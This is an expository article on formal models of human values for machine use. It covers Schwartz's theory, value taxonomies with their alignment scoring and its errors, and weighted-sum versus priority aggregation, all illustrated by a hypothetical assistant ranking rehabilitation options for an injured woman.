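# Representing a Person's Values for Machine Use: Formal Models, Transfer Between Contexts, and Stability

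## What a value is, and what a machine needs from one

Value representation is the study of how to write down what a person cares about so that a computer system can act on it. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and takes most of its ideas about values from social psychology. It is needed in practice because people delegate decisions to software, and situations eventually arise that they never described.

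Suppose that Ines has let a software assistant book her travel for three years. In that time her son has offered forty times to drive her to her sister's house, and she has taken the train every time. Then she breaks a hip, and while she is too ill to answer questions, the assistant has to rank three options for her rehabilitation: a clinic, her own flat with her son there every day, or her own flat without him but with handrails and grocery deliveries. The assistant has a complete record of her travel choices, but it includes no choices about rehabilitation. At least three explanations also fit the record equally well. If Ines refuses lifts because she wants to manage by herself, the flat without her son comes first. If she refuses them to spare him the trouble, the clinic probably comes first. If she just likes trains, the bookings don't help rank the options. Forty more bookings like these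 would not help either, because they would also fit all three explanations.

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) calls it hazardous to infer a person's basic values from particular opinions, because any one opinion may reflect several values. For example, a survey respondent who picks free speech as the most important goal for the country is presumably tolerant and open-minded, but could instead be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control.

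### Values, preferences, goals and norms

A value is a general standard that a person uses to judge options as better or worse. Independence is a value for Ines if she judges lifts, clinics and bank accounts by it. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as Ines's ranking of the 9:40 train above a lift from her son. Values may help explain preferences, so they would be useful to an assistant that has a list of her preferences.

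A goal is a state of affairs that someone tries to bring about. Ines, for example, wants to be at her sister's by lunch on Friday. By Friday afternoon that goal has lapsed, but her independence matters to her as much as before. The distinction between goals and values is less sharp than this example suggests, since Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as a special kind of goal that holds across situations and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life.

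A norm is a rule about what people must, may or must not do, such as the rule that passengers buy a ticket before they board. Norms come from a group, and a person can obey one while rejecting it. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives an example from Cristina Bicchieri's work. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys find low personal support for female genital cutting, yet the practice is widespread. People can sustain such a norm because each believes that the others approve of it. A system that inferred values directly from behavior there would misjudge many people.

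Definitions of "value" differ in breadth. Schwartz counts security and independence as values, but not thirst or a preference for blue ties. Friedman, Kahn and Borning count whatever people consider important in life. Their *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, which describes a method for building human values into technology from the start of the design, includes morning tea among its examples and also lists colour preferences in a computer interface as personal values. The narrower usage is better for acting in new situations, because a liking for morning tea helps predict little beyond mornings and tea.

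Efforts to make machines respect such standards are about as old as computing. Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of cybernetics, argued in the 1950s that technology could help create a more just society if people kept control of it. Engineers have since taken two main approaches. In the first, designers write principles or norms into a program, which then checks actions against them. Anyone can verify compliance with such rules, but someone has to foresee the cases and redesign the system when the requirements change. In the second, people label many examples of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, and an algorithm generalises from the labels.

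The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* raises two objections to learning from cases alone. First, the aim behind each example stays implicit, and even the designer may not know it. Second, a single act can serve one value and go against another, each to some degree, so a simple label misdescribes it. The paper gives arguments and no experiments, but both objections apply to Ines's train tickets. It proposes giving the software the values themselves, as permanent goals that a system can satisfy more or less fully but never finishes pursuing.

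### Schwartz's theory and its questionnaires

That proposal, like much of the formal work that followed, starts from Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz reasons that every person and society has to cope with three requirements: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. People express these requirements to each other as values. From the three requirements he derives ten basic values, each with its own central goal. Later research found that respondents reliably distinguish about nineteen, and *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) presents these alongside the original ten.

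| Group | Basic value | Central goal | Finer values in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Same |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Same |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Same |
| | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
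| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| | Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Same |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

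The later version adds two values that lie on borders between the groups: face (keeping up one's public image) and humility.

The more original part of the theory is how Schwartz arranges the values on a circle, according to what happens when a person pursues two of them at once. Seeking personal success tends to interfere with helping others, so achievement and benevolence lie on opposite sides. Tradition and stimulation also conflict, since accepting inherited customs leaves less room for novelty. Benevolence and conformity are neighbours because both call for conduct that one's close group approves of. The circle is a continuum that can be divided wherever convenient, so the number of values could increase from ten to nineteen without a change to the theory.

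The circle is more useful than a plain list of values for predicting choices because it shows how a behaviour's or attitude's links to different values are related. The link is usually strongest with one value and weakens in both directions around the circle. Religiosity, for example, has its most positive link with tradition, and the link declines around the circle to hedonism, where it is least positive or most negative. Good evidence about one of Ines's values is therefore weak evidence about the rest. This supports only a first guess, because the pattern describes groups of respondents and any single person may depart from it.

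The evidence for the theory is broad but somewhat lopsided. By 1994 Schwartz had results from 25,863 people in 97 samples and 44 countries, but 83 of the samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students, and he limits his claims to literate cultures. A reanalysis of 88 samples from 40 countries, *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, confirmed the ten types and found 44 single values whose meaning was highly consistent across cultures. In the average sample, however, about 16 percent of single values did not fall under the type the theory assigns them to, which means that people there understood those values a little differently.

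Schwartz's questionnaires use two methods to measure how important each value is to a person. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 abstract terms, each with a short explanation, as guiding principles in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to my values). They first pick out their most and least important values, which anchors their use of the scale. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has versions of 21, 40 and 57 items, describes people ("It is important to her to have a good time") and asks how similar each one is to the respondent. Respondents therefore only have to recognise their values in somebody else, rather than report them directly as the survey requires. Because most conduct involves a trade-off, researchers using either questionnaire can work out a person's priorities by comparing their ratings with one another.

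These instruments work well for comparing populations but seem less adequate for acting on behalf of one person. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of reliability with a maximum of 1, is high when the items meant to measure one value rise and fall together. Its average over the ten values is 0.57 for the shortest portrait questionnaire, which the European Social Survey uses, and 0.77 for the newest one. Reliability is limited partly because only two or three questions cover a broad value, but a single person's score on, say, self-direction from the short form still contains a good deal of noise.

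### Whether a value transcends its situation

Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky, in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (1987), defined values by five features that recur in the literature:

1. A value is a concept or belief.
2. It concerns end states or conduct that the person finds desirable.
3. It transcends specific situations.
4. It guides how the person selects or evaluates behaviour and events.
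5. It has a place in an order of importance among the person's other values.

Schwartz adds in his survey proposal that an action is guided by the trade-off among all the values it involves. Attending church, for example, may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Each value counts according to its relevance to the act and its importance to the person.

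An assistant that must act in unfamiliar situations depends most on the third feature. Schwartz illustrates it with obedience and honesty, which may be relevant at work, at school, in sport and in politics, among friends and among strangers, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern specific acts, objects or situations. He claims only that a value is relevant in many situations, not that it matters equally or requires the same thing in all of them. His questionnaires name no context, and he acknowledges in his guide to them that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones. Researchers studying values at work or in the family can reword the instructions.

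Critics of value-sensitive design mostly dispute how far a value means the same thing everywhere. Friedman and colleagues hold that certain values are universal but are expressed differently across cultures and periods. Inuit families in an igloo, for example, secure some privacy through conventions rather than the separate rooms that most Western homes rely on. Friedman and colleagues also observe that cultures appear more alike when a value is described abstractly than when it is described in terms of concrete acts, so some of the disagreement is about the level of description. Critics within engineering ethics think that the approach still assumes too much uniformity. *Putting Values in Context* finds in it a tacit assumption that values mean the same in every context and culture, and van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, objects that the literature on value-sensitive design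 has paid little attention to how values change while people adopt and use a system.

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, the computer scientists Osman and d'Inverno (2024) accept four of the five features but disagree with the third, because they think the exact meaning of a value varies with the context and over time. Their main example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody asks for more help than she gives. Volunteers who supported older people could not use that rule, because the older people mostly needed help and had none to offer. The volunteers instead took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among themselves.

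Neither example shows one person meaning two things by the same word, because the mothers and the volunteers were different groups, as are the Inuit and the inhabitants of Western houses. A defender of Schwartz can also reply that both communities wanted a fair sharing of burdens and differed only in who could bear them. That seems right, but a programmer can't apply "a fair sharing of burdens" without a grounding, a rule for what counts as serving the value in that context and by how much.

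### What a usable representation must do

Any record of a person's values that a machine is to use must therefore meet three demands. The first is that the person can understand it. Osman and d'Inverno concede that a machine could manage with the measurable conditions alone, but they keep the abstract names above those conditions so that people can reflect on their values, argue about them and revise them. This matters more for a personal assistant, because only Ines can say that its record of her values is wrong, and she would struggle to do that if the record were a table of numerical parameters.

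A program must also be able to compute from the record how well each option serves each value. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* recommends a scale from complete neglect to perfect compliance instead of a yes or no. A motto such as "live and let live" meets the first requirement, but a program can't use it to compute how well an option serves the value.

Finally, the record has to help predict the person's choices in situations they have not yet faced. Ines's bookings are easy to read and process, but they don't meet this requirement. A value that meets it works as a signal, meaning information from one situation that improves guesses about her choices in another, beyond what one would guess anyway. The assistant learns almost nothing from knowing that Ines wants to avoid a second fall, since nearly everyone with a broken hip does, but it learns a lot from knowing that she would accept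 a higher risk of falling in order to live alone.

### Three kinds of stability

A signal is useful only if it is still accurate where and when someone relies on it. A person's values must therefore be stable over time, across situations and across ways of asking about them, and they can be stable in one of these ways but not the others.

Stability over time means that Ines still cares about the same things as when she last described her values. Many psychologists expect this of adults. Van de Poel cites the view that values form before adulthood and change little afterwards, but also cites studies that suggest adults' values change after migration, education, terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the Covid pandemic.

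A value is stable between situations if it guides a person's conduct in one part of life and also in another. Ines might refuse lifts every year but readily hand her tax return to her son each time it is due. Her independence would be stable over time, but her choices about travel would be a poor guide to her choices about money.

Stability between ways of asking means that a survey, an interview and a series of choices, put to the same person in the same week, yield the same values. Schwartz reports a failure of this kind in a four-question battery by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. The battery sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially.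 The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A researcher who used only the prices item during a period of inflation could therefore record a shift towards materialism that the jobs item would not have shown. An assistant that questions Ines in only one way runs the same risk, because if her answers change, it will not know whether her values or her circumstances have changed.

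## Giving a named value a measurable meaning in a context

Someone has to choose independence as one of the values to ask about before an assistant can ask Ines how much it matters to her. Someone also has to define what independence means for her options, a clinic and two arrangements of her own flat, before the assistant can use her answer. Measuring Ines's values carefully afterwards will not correct a mistake in either decision.

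### Where the list of values comes from

A designer can take a ready-made list of values, usually Schwartz's, or draw up a new one for the context. A ready-made list uses the same terms in every context, but people may find them hard to apply. In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a country planning its move to green energy. A survey could ask citizens to choose between security and self-direction, or between landscape preservation and energy independence. They conjecture that lay people would find the second choice easier, and that policymakers would learn more from it.

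A value is called context-specific if it applies in a context and has a definition made for that context. For example, privacy matters when people share information on social media, while physical health mostly does not. Privacy has several meanings, including being left alone, but for social media it is defined as the ability to control what others collect and pass on about oneself.

Their method, Axies (from the Greek word for values), has a small group of people draw up such a list by reading what others have written about the context. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, applied it to 59,461 opinions about relaxing Covid-19 measures in the Netherlands and 3,221 about sustainable energy. The opinions came from consultations in which citizens choose among policy options, within the constraints that the government faces, and may explain their choices. One participant who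 wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that loneliness kills more people than the virus does. The method has three stages:

1. **Exploration.** Each annotator works alone. A language model turns every opinion into a vector of 768 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lie close together. The program then shows the opinion that lies farthest from those the group has already seen and from the values this annotator has already noted. The annotator names the value behind the opinion, adds keywords, and stops when new opinions no longer change the list.
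2. **Consolidation.** The group pools its lists and compares the values in pairs, starting with the most similar pair. It merges the two values, rewords them or leaves them alone.
3. **Reflection.** The group checks each value against Schwartz's defining features, except the claim that values transcend situations. It also writes a defining goal, which states what a person who holds the value in this context wants.

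One Covid value identified this way was mental health, with the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress. Showing the most distant opinion first lets a few people cover a large collection without reading all of it. They also see unusual opinions early, so the finished list shows which values occur but not how common they are.

The 2022 study compared these lists with Schwartz's. Six annotators in two groups produced the lists, and two policy experts and 72 crowd workers evaluated them. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the Axies lists are more specific to their context than Schwartz's, that they are better suited to labelling opinions, and that the result does not depend on who applies the method. The greater specificity is unsurprising because the method aims for it. The labelling result is more informative because the crowd workers had to use the lists on real opinions. The claim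 that any group would produce much the same list rests on two groups of three people. None of the study's five questions was whether a list helps predict what a person will choose.

Two other papers give evidence that a universal list of values can miss what a context needs. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI adapt to each other, adds a fifth group, "Desired Values for AI Tools", to Schwartz's four. This group consists of usability and human-likeness. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes a similar gap at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The hospital supplied the four standard values of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life came up only when the doctors discussed their work.

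Schwartz's list is nevertheless broad. *Values in the Wild* (2025) lists 3,307 values that the AI model Claude expressed in real conversations and 2,483 that users stated. All of Schwartz's values seem to have an equivalent among Claude's. Practical and epistemic values dominate, however, and few older frameworks include any like "logical coherence". Much of this emphasis probably reflects the work people give an AI assistant rather than what they care about elsewhere.

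*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which builds its own list of values from data, repeats a warning from research on machine moral judgment that such methods can reproduce the data's cultural and social biases. The Covid list describes participants in a Dutch consultation, so it may not fit a Spanish hospital.

The more serious difficulty for an assistant like Ines's is that a context-specific value may not apply outside its context. A list made from her travel records might contain "getting there without asking a relative", which is clear and easy to measure but doesn't help choose a clinic or a flat. "Independence" applies to both choices, but only once someone has defined it for each.

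### A value as a graph

Osman and d’Inverno keep the general and specific meanings of a value together in one structure, which they call a value taxonomy. Formally it is a triple V = (N, E, I):

- N is a set of nodes. Label nodes carry names, such as fairness or reciprocity. Property nodes carry conditions that a program can check, such as a limit on how often a member asks for help.
- E is a set of arrows, each running from a more general node to a more specific one.
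- I is a function that gives each node an importance or marks its importance as undefined. They use a scale from −1 (opposed to the value) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (of the utmost importance).

The arrows never form a loop, but a node can have more than one parent. For example, equal treatment is a specific form of both equality and social justice. Property nodes, which hold the computable conditions, cannot have children, so a program doesn't have to determine whether a condition near the top should count for more than one near the bottom.

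The uHelp app provides the worked example. Fairness sits at the top and divides into reciprocity and fair treatment. Reciprocity leads to balanced give and take, which was what fairness meant to the single mothers, and below that are two alternative properties:

- p₁ compares a member's requests for help with the number of times she offered to help.
- p₂ compares her requests with the number of times somebody actually chose her to help.

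Osman and d'Inverno imagine an app that starts with p₂ alone. Some members volunteer but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for anything. Adding p₁ fixes this because it gives them credit for offering.

Fair treatment leads to the balanced division of labour that the volunteers for older people wanted. The property for balanced division, p₃, measures how far the distribution of tasks departs from an even one and requires the difference to stay below a threshold. Fair treatment also leads to fair reward, the idea that demanding tasks deserve more credit. Nobody has written a property for fair reward, so a program can't yet take it into account.

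Even p₃ depends on a threshold that its writer must choose. The p₃ score is 1 when everyone does equal work, 0 at the threshold and −1 at the largest possible difference. Suppose the workloads differ from an even split by 0.2 on a scale that ends at 1. The score is 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, 0 with a threshold of 0.2, and about −0.11 with a threshold of 0.1. The same week of volunteering can count as fairly even, neutral or slightly unfair, depending on a threshold that the volunteers may never see. Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the names of the values and engineers to define the properties, though they say a program might also learn properties from past interactions.

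An engineer might measure Ines's independence by the share of daily tasks she does without help. Grocery deliveries would then count as a loss of independence. But Ines may think paying a shop to deliver is quite different from relying on her son, in which case this measure ranks her options by something she doesn't care about.

### How importance moves through the graph

Few people could assign an importance to every node, so Osman and d'Inverno let them assign some and have a program calculate the rest. The calculation follows a coherence rule: the importance of a parent must be an aggregate of the importances of its children. They ask three things of the aggregation:

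- The order of the children makes no difference.
- If all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- Raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

It follows that a parent is never more important than its most important child or less important than its least important one. Osman and d'Inverno use the simple average in their example and give an algorithm that fills in missing values. If a parent's importance is missing, the algorithm averages the importance of its children. If one child's importance is missing, it assigns the number that makes the children's average equal the parent's importance. If all the numbers are present but inconsistent, it reports an error and stops.

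This can produce an importance that is off the scale. If somebody gives fairness an importance of 0.9 and one of its two branches 0.5, the other branch must have 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, and the printed algorithm does not check for this.

The average also causes trouble when a community rejects one meaning of a value. These are the importances in the uHelp example:

| Property | Volunteers helping older people | Single mothers, after a later revision |
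|---|---|---|
| p₁: requests against offers | 0 | 0.8 |
| p₂: requests against times chosen | 0 | 0 |
| p₃: even division of tasks | 0.9 | 0.7 |

For the volunteers, reciprocity has an importance of 0 and fair treatment has 0.9, so the average for fairness should be 0.45. Osman and d'Inverno give fairness 0.9 because they first remove the branches with zero importance. That seems right, since the volunteers care about fairness as much as the mothers do and only understand it differently. But they describe the removal as an optional step to make the diagram easier to read, and here it doubles the importance of fairness.

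The underlying problem is that importance scores are used to represent both how a value is grounded in a context and how high a priority it is. A zero on p₁ means that fairness here doesn't mean give and take, but averaging in that zero lowers the score for fairness itself, as if fairness mattered less. Osman and d'Inverno point out that Schwartz also calculates the importance of a broad value as an average over narrower ones. His items, however, are several measurements of one thing, whereas p₁ and p₃ can be alternatives, and a community that adopts only one of them doesn't thereby value fairness less. Using the highest importance among the children would also satisfy all three conditions, and would give the volunteers 0.9 whether or not anyone removes the unused branches.

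### Calculating an alignment score

With properties and importances in place, a program can calculate how well some conduct serves the value. It first works out a degree of satisfaction for each property. It then multiplies each one by the property's importance, adds up the products and divides by the number of properties:

alignment = (I(p₁) × s(p₁) + I(p₃) × s(p₃) + …) / number of properties

In the example, a mutual-aid community has rules that spread tasks evenly, so p₃ has a satisfaction of 0.9. Its incentives to volunteer work only moderately well, so p₁ has a satisfaction of 0.5. The importance of p₁ is 1 and that of p₃ is 0.5. The alignment score for fairness is therefore (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

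Suppose the community now gives fair reward its first property, with an importance of 0.1, and satisfies it completely. The score becomes (0.5 + 0.45 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.35, a fall of about a quarter, even though the members behave exactly as before. An administrator could therefore raise the score by deleting properties of low importance.

The cause is the divisor. Osman and d'Inverno call the formula a weighted average, but a weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, and theirs divides by the number of properties. For this reason the original community could never score more than (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, even with both properties fully satisfied. Dividing by the total importance instead gives 0.95 / 1.5, or about 0.63, and adding the third property raises this slightly to 1.05 / 1.6, or about 0.66. (If some importances are negative, the divisor has to ignore their signs.)

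The optional pruning also affects the result. The figure of 0.475 excludes p₂, which has zero importance for this community. If p₂ stayed in the graph, the program would divide by three and return about 0.32. Dividing by the total importance instead would give the same result with or without p₂.

None of this changes how a program ranks options that it scores on the same properties, because the divisor is the same for each. An assistant comparing Ines's three options on independence alone would therefore be unaffected. Errors appear when someone compares scores between communities, tracks a score as the taxonomy grows, sets a pass mark, or adds scores for different values. Representing a person's values requires at least the last of these.

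### A grounding that reverses its value

The incorrect divisor at least leaves good conduct ahead of bad. The property p₁ has a more basic fault. It should catch the greedy members whom the single mothers wanted to keep out, who ask for help and never offer it. The definition of a taxonomy gives a matching example of a property, that a member offers help more often than she asks for it. But the formula for p₁ reads:

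p₁ = requests / offers > 1

As printed, a member satisfies this condition when she asks for help more often than she offers it.

The scoring rule has the same direction as the inequality, so the problem is more than a misplaced sign. If R is the ratio of requests to offers, satisfaction is (R − 1) / (R_max − 1) when R is above 1, and R − 1 otherwise, where R_max is the highest ratio the designer allows for. The table applies the rule to four imaginary members, with R_max set to 5. The last column shows the result when R is instead offers divided by requests.

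| Requests | Offers | Satisfaction as printed | Satisfaction with the fraction turned round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −0.8 | 1 |

The member who takes most gets full marks for fairness, and the one who gives most gets a score close to the minimum.

Osman and d'Inverno printed the same property and scoring rule in the 2024 conference version and kept both in the February 2026 revision. Their longer paper also includes them, and explains in words that satisfaction rises as the ratio climbs above 1. Most likely, someone inverted the fraction at the start and derived everything else from it correctly. The surrounding text clearly fits the intended meaning. In the story about p₂, for example, the app blocks members whom nobody chose to help, although the printed formula would give those members the best scores.

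The error doesn't show in the worked example, which has an alignment score of 0.475, because the example assumes a satisfaction of 0.5 instead of calculating it. With R_max at 5, a satisfaction of 0.5 would mean that members make three requests for every offer. Inverting the fraction changes the satisfaction to −0.67 and the alignment score to about −0.11, so the same community would count as moderately fair under the printed formula and slightly unfair under the corrected one. Incentives to volunteer are supposed to raise the score, but under the printed formula they would lower it, because more offers reduce the ratio of requests to offers.

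Nothing else in the model would reveal the mistake. The label above the property would still be "balanced give and take", and the importances would still average correctly. If the mothers decided that fairness mattered even more, the program would increase its reward for taking. The mothers are best able to object, but they discuss the labels, while the engineers write the formulas. The abstract names are supposed to let people check the model, but here everyone would read them and feel reassured while the program did the opposite of what they had agreed.

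The designer can catch this before anyone relies on a property by describing two or three imaginary cases that the stakeholders can easily rank, such as a member who only takes and a member who mostly gives, and checking that the program ranks them the same way. For Ines's independence, the cases might be a week in which she cooked and washed by herself and a week in which her son did everything, which she can judge without reading a formula.

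Such a test can also reveal subtler faults. Even with the fraction turned round, a member who asks as often as she offers scores 0, and the score rises the more her offers exceed her requests, so it measures generosity. If the mothers meant balance, the score should be highest when requests and offers are equal, and a member who gives constantly and never asks should also cause some concern.

### Importance that starts afresh in each context

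A taxonomy can grow as an app reaches new communities. When uHelp reached the volunteers who help older people, the general taxonomy gained the branch about dividing labour. The single mothers could then see that branch, and in the example they adopt it alongside their own, which gives the importances in the right-hand column of the earlier table. This sharing between communities is an advantage of keeping all the meanings in one graph.

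Each context then gets its own version of the taxonomy, V_c = (N, E, I_c), with the same nodes N and arrows E as the general taxonomy but its own importance function I_c. Setting a meaning's importance to zero drops it from a context it doesn't suit. Osman and d'Inverno add that a node's importance in a context is independent of its importance in the general taxonomy.

Applied to one person, that clause removes any reason to expect her values to carry over between contexts. Suppose Ines's assistant has worked out that independence has an importance of 0.8 when she travels. The definition still allows its importance to be 0.8, 0 or −0.8 when she chooses where to recover. The coherence rule doesn't limit this difference, because it only relates parents to children within one context. The two contexts share only a set of names and a set of possible groundings. A model that permits every combination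 of importances can't predict what Ines will do, although it can record whatever she does.

Osman and d'Inverno reasonably regard differences between the general taxonomy and a context as "expected and entirely normal". Reciprocity, for instance, may be very important to uHelp overall but matter less to volunteers who help older people. A defender could add that the taxonomy is a notation for values, makes no claim about how people behave, and would be a poor notation if it could not describe an inconsistent person. Their longer paper also leaves room for a stricter rule. It describes a context by a set of properties that a system can detect, and its algorithm uses a function to calculate each node's importance from those properties. The paper leaves the content of that function to future work.

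For Ines's assistant, that function has to do most of the work. It needs a rule that links importance in one context to importance in another, and Schwartz's account of action suggests one, because he treats a value's relevance to a situation and its importance to the person as separate things. In the notation above, the constraint would be:

I_c(n) = r_c(n) × I(n)

Here I(n) is how much the value matters to Ines in general, and r_c(n) is how relevant it is in context c, from 0 to 1. If independence has a relevance of 0.5 to travel and the assistant observes an importance of 0.4 there, it can infer a general importance of 0.8. If independence is fully relevant to rehabilitation, the assistant should expect an importance of 0.8 there too. If Ines then shows no interest in independence, the prediction was wrong. The volunteers' zero for reciprocity is consistent with this rule, since reciprocity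 has little relevance where the older people cannot give help in return.

The equation is a constraint only if relevance is set by something other than Ines's own choices. If the assistant can pick a new relevance for a value whenever she makes an unexpected choice, it can explain away any apparent loss of interest in that value, and it is again treating the contexts as largely unrelated. One solution is to estimate relevance from how much independence counts, on average, for other people facing the same kind of decision, and to use the same estimate for everyone. Only the general importance she gives independence is then specific to Ines, and the assistant can learn this from her train journeys and test it against her choice of where to recover.

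## Weighing one value against another

Suppose the assistant has an exact score for how well each of Ines's three options serves her independence. It still can't rank them, because she also cares about her safety, and the clinic is probably the safest place to recover. It has to combine the scores for the two values, and different ways of combining them can put different options first.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) formally defines how a person weighs values against each other. Every option has an alignment score for each value. A person's value system is a ranking of all the options, with ties allowed, that combines those scores according to how much each value matters to her. A value system function is a formula that turns an option's scores into one number, so that options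 she ranks higher get higher numbers. Many formulas can represent the same value system, because only the order of the numbers matters.

### Adding up weighted scores

The simplest such formula multiplies each score by an importance weight and adds the results. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate it with a driver choosing between a short trip through a congested city centre, which burns a lot of fuel, and a highway route that takes slightly longer but burns much less. Efficiency is scored by travel time and sustainability by fuel burned, and both scores are negative because more time or fuel is worse. This driver considers efficiency twice as important, so efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1.

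| | City centre | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency score | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Sustainability score | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Total with weights 2 and 1 | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Total if the efficiency scores double | −9.2 | −9.6 |

The highway scores higher overall, even though the driver cares more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, which counts double, but 0.8 higher on sustainability.

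The last row of the table shows what happens if a programmer changes the unit of time, say from hours to half-hours. The efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2, and the city centre now ranks higher, although the roads and the driver are the same. To restore the original ranking, the programmer would have to halve the efficiency weight.

A weight is therefore an exchange rate between two scales. In the original units, a weight of 2 means one unit of efficiency is worth two units of sustainability to this driver. The highway stays ahead as long as the ratio of the weights is below 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. Rescaling the weights from 2 and 1 to two thirds and one third makes them add up to 1 and look like percentages, but they still depend just as much on the units.

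Importance ratings from a questionnaire do not supply these exchange rates. If Ines rates self-direction 6 and security 3 on Schwartz's survey, she has not said how much extra risk of falling she would accept to cook her own meals. The assistant would have to ask about specific amounts of each, and ask again in any part of her life where the scales differ. The faulty divisor in Osman and d'Inverno's alignment formula is also a problem here, because adding a property to a value has the same effect on its existing properties as cutting the value's weight.

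### When a weighted sum is legitimate

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a weighted sum and acknowledge that this assumption is strict. It rules out, for instance, anyone who wants to see a value demoted. The assumption is convenient partly because they treat a journey as a series of road segments, and a weighted sum gives the same total whether a program scores the whole journey or adds up the scores of its segments. They hypothesise that such a model can reproduce the results of people's deliberation, though not the way people deliberate, and leave testing this in real settings to future work.

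Whether a weighted sum can describe a particular person depends largely on a condition that decision theorists call preferential independence. The condition holds if, for any group of values, the person's ranking of options that differ only on those values stays the same whatever the levels of the values the options share. Every weighted sum satisfies it, because a value on which two options score the same adds the same amount to both totals and so doesn't affect which is higher.

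Ines could easily violate it. Suppose she is comparing two ways of living in her flat:

- The first scores 0.8 for independence and 0.4 for safety.
- The second scores 0.4 for independence and 0.8 for safety.

She chooses the first option if neighbours drop in every few hours, because somebody would soon find her after a fall, and the second if she would see nobody for days. In each situation she would have the same company under either option, so company cancels out of the comparison. The first option's score minus the second's is therefore 0.4 times the independence weight minus 0.4 times the safety weight in both situations. No single pair of weights can make this difference positive in one situation and negative in the other, so the model can't reproduce both choices.

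A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the fault lies in how safety is grounded. If the safety score included how soon help would arrive, the neighbours would raise it, and the conflict might disappear. That is a good repair here, and a violation is often a sign that a grounding has left something out. But if a designer makes such repairs for every pair of values, each score ends up mixing several values, and Ines can no longer check one value at a time.

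Some researchers explicitly model how values interact. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, which covers 57 papers, describes two systems that use all ten of Schwartz's values. These systems strengthen or weaken the effect of one value depending on whether related values support or conflict with it.

Preferential independence also does not fully justify a weighted sum. With three or more values, and some technical conditions, it guarantees that a person's ranking can be written as a sum, but each score may first have to be transformed nonlinearly. (Two values require an additional condition.) A weighted sum of the raw scores assumes that each extra unit of a value counts the same, however much of that value there already is. For Ines, going from no independence to a little would have to matter exactly as much as going from nearly complete to complete independence.

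### An option that no weights select

A simple example shows what the straight-line assumption can cost. Suppose three options have these scores for independence and safety:

- Living alone without any help: (1, 0)
- The clinic: (0, 1)
- Living alone with handrails and deliveries: (0.4, 0.4)

Let the weight for independence be w and the weight for safety 1 − w. The three options' totals are then w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of the first two totals is always 0.5 or more, so the third option never comes first. Many people would still choose it, because it is the only option that doesn't give up one of the values completely. An assistant could not find any weights that explain this choice.

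Applying a curve to the scores can solve this. If the assistant takes the square root of each score, early gains count more than later ones, and the third option scores about 0.63 for both values. With equal weights, its total is also about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. The assistant could instead choose the option whose lowest score is highest, which is again the third, but this only makes sense if 0.4 for independence is comparable to 0.4 for safety.

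The blind spot matters less for choices that people make many times. Someone who alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both values. Alternating may be fine for weekend plans, but it wouldn't work for Ines to have complete safety one week and none the next, because a fall in the second week could break her other hip.

### Strict priority and partial orders

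A strict priority order avoids exchange rates. The assistant compares options on the most important value and looks at the next value only if the options tie. If efficiency has priority, the driver takes the city route regardless of fuel, because its efficiency score of −1.8 is better than −2.1. Measuring time in half-hours instead of hours doesn't change the choice, because the efficiency scores stay in the same order.

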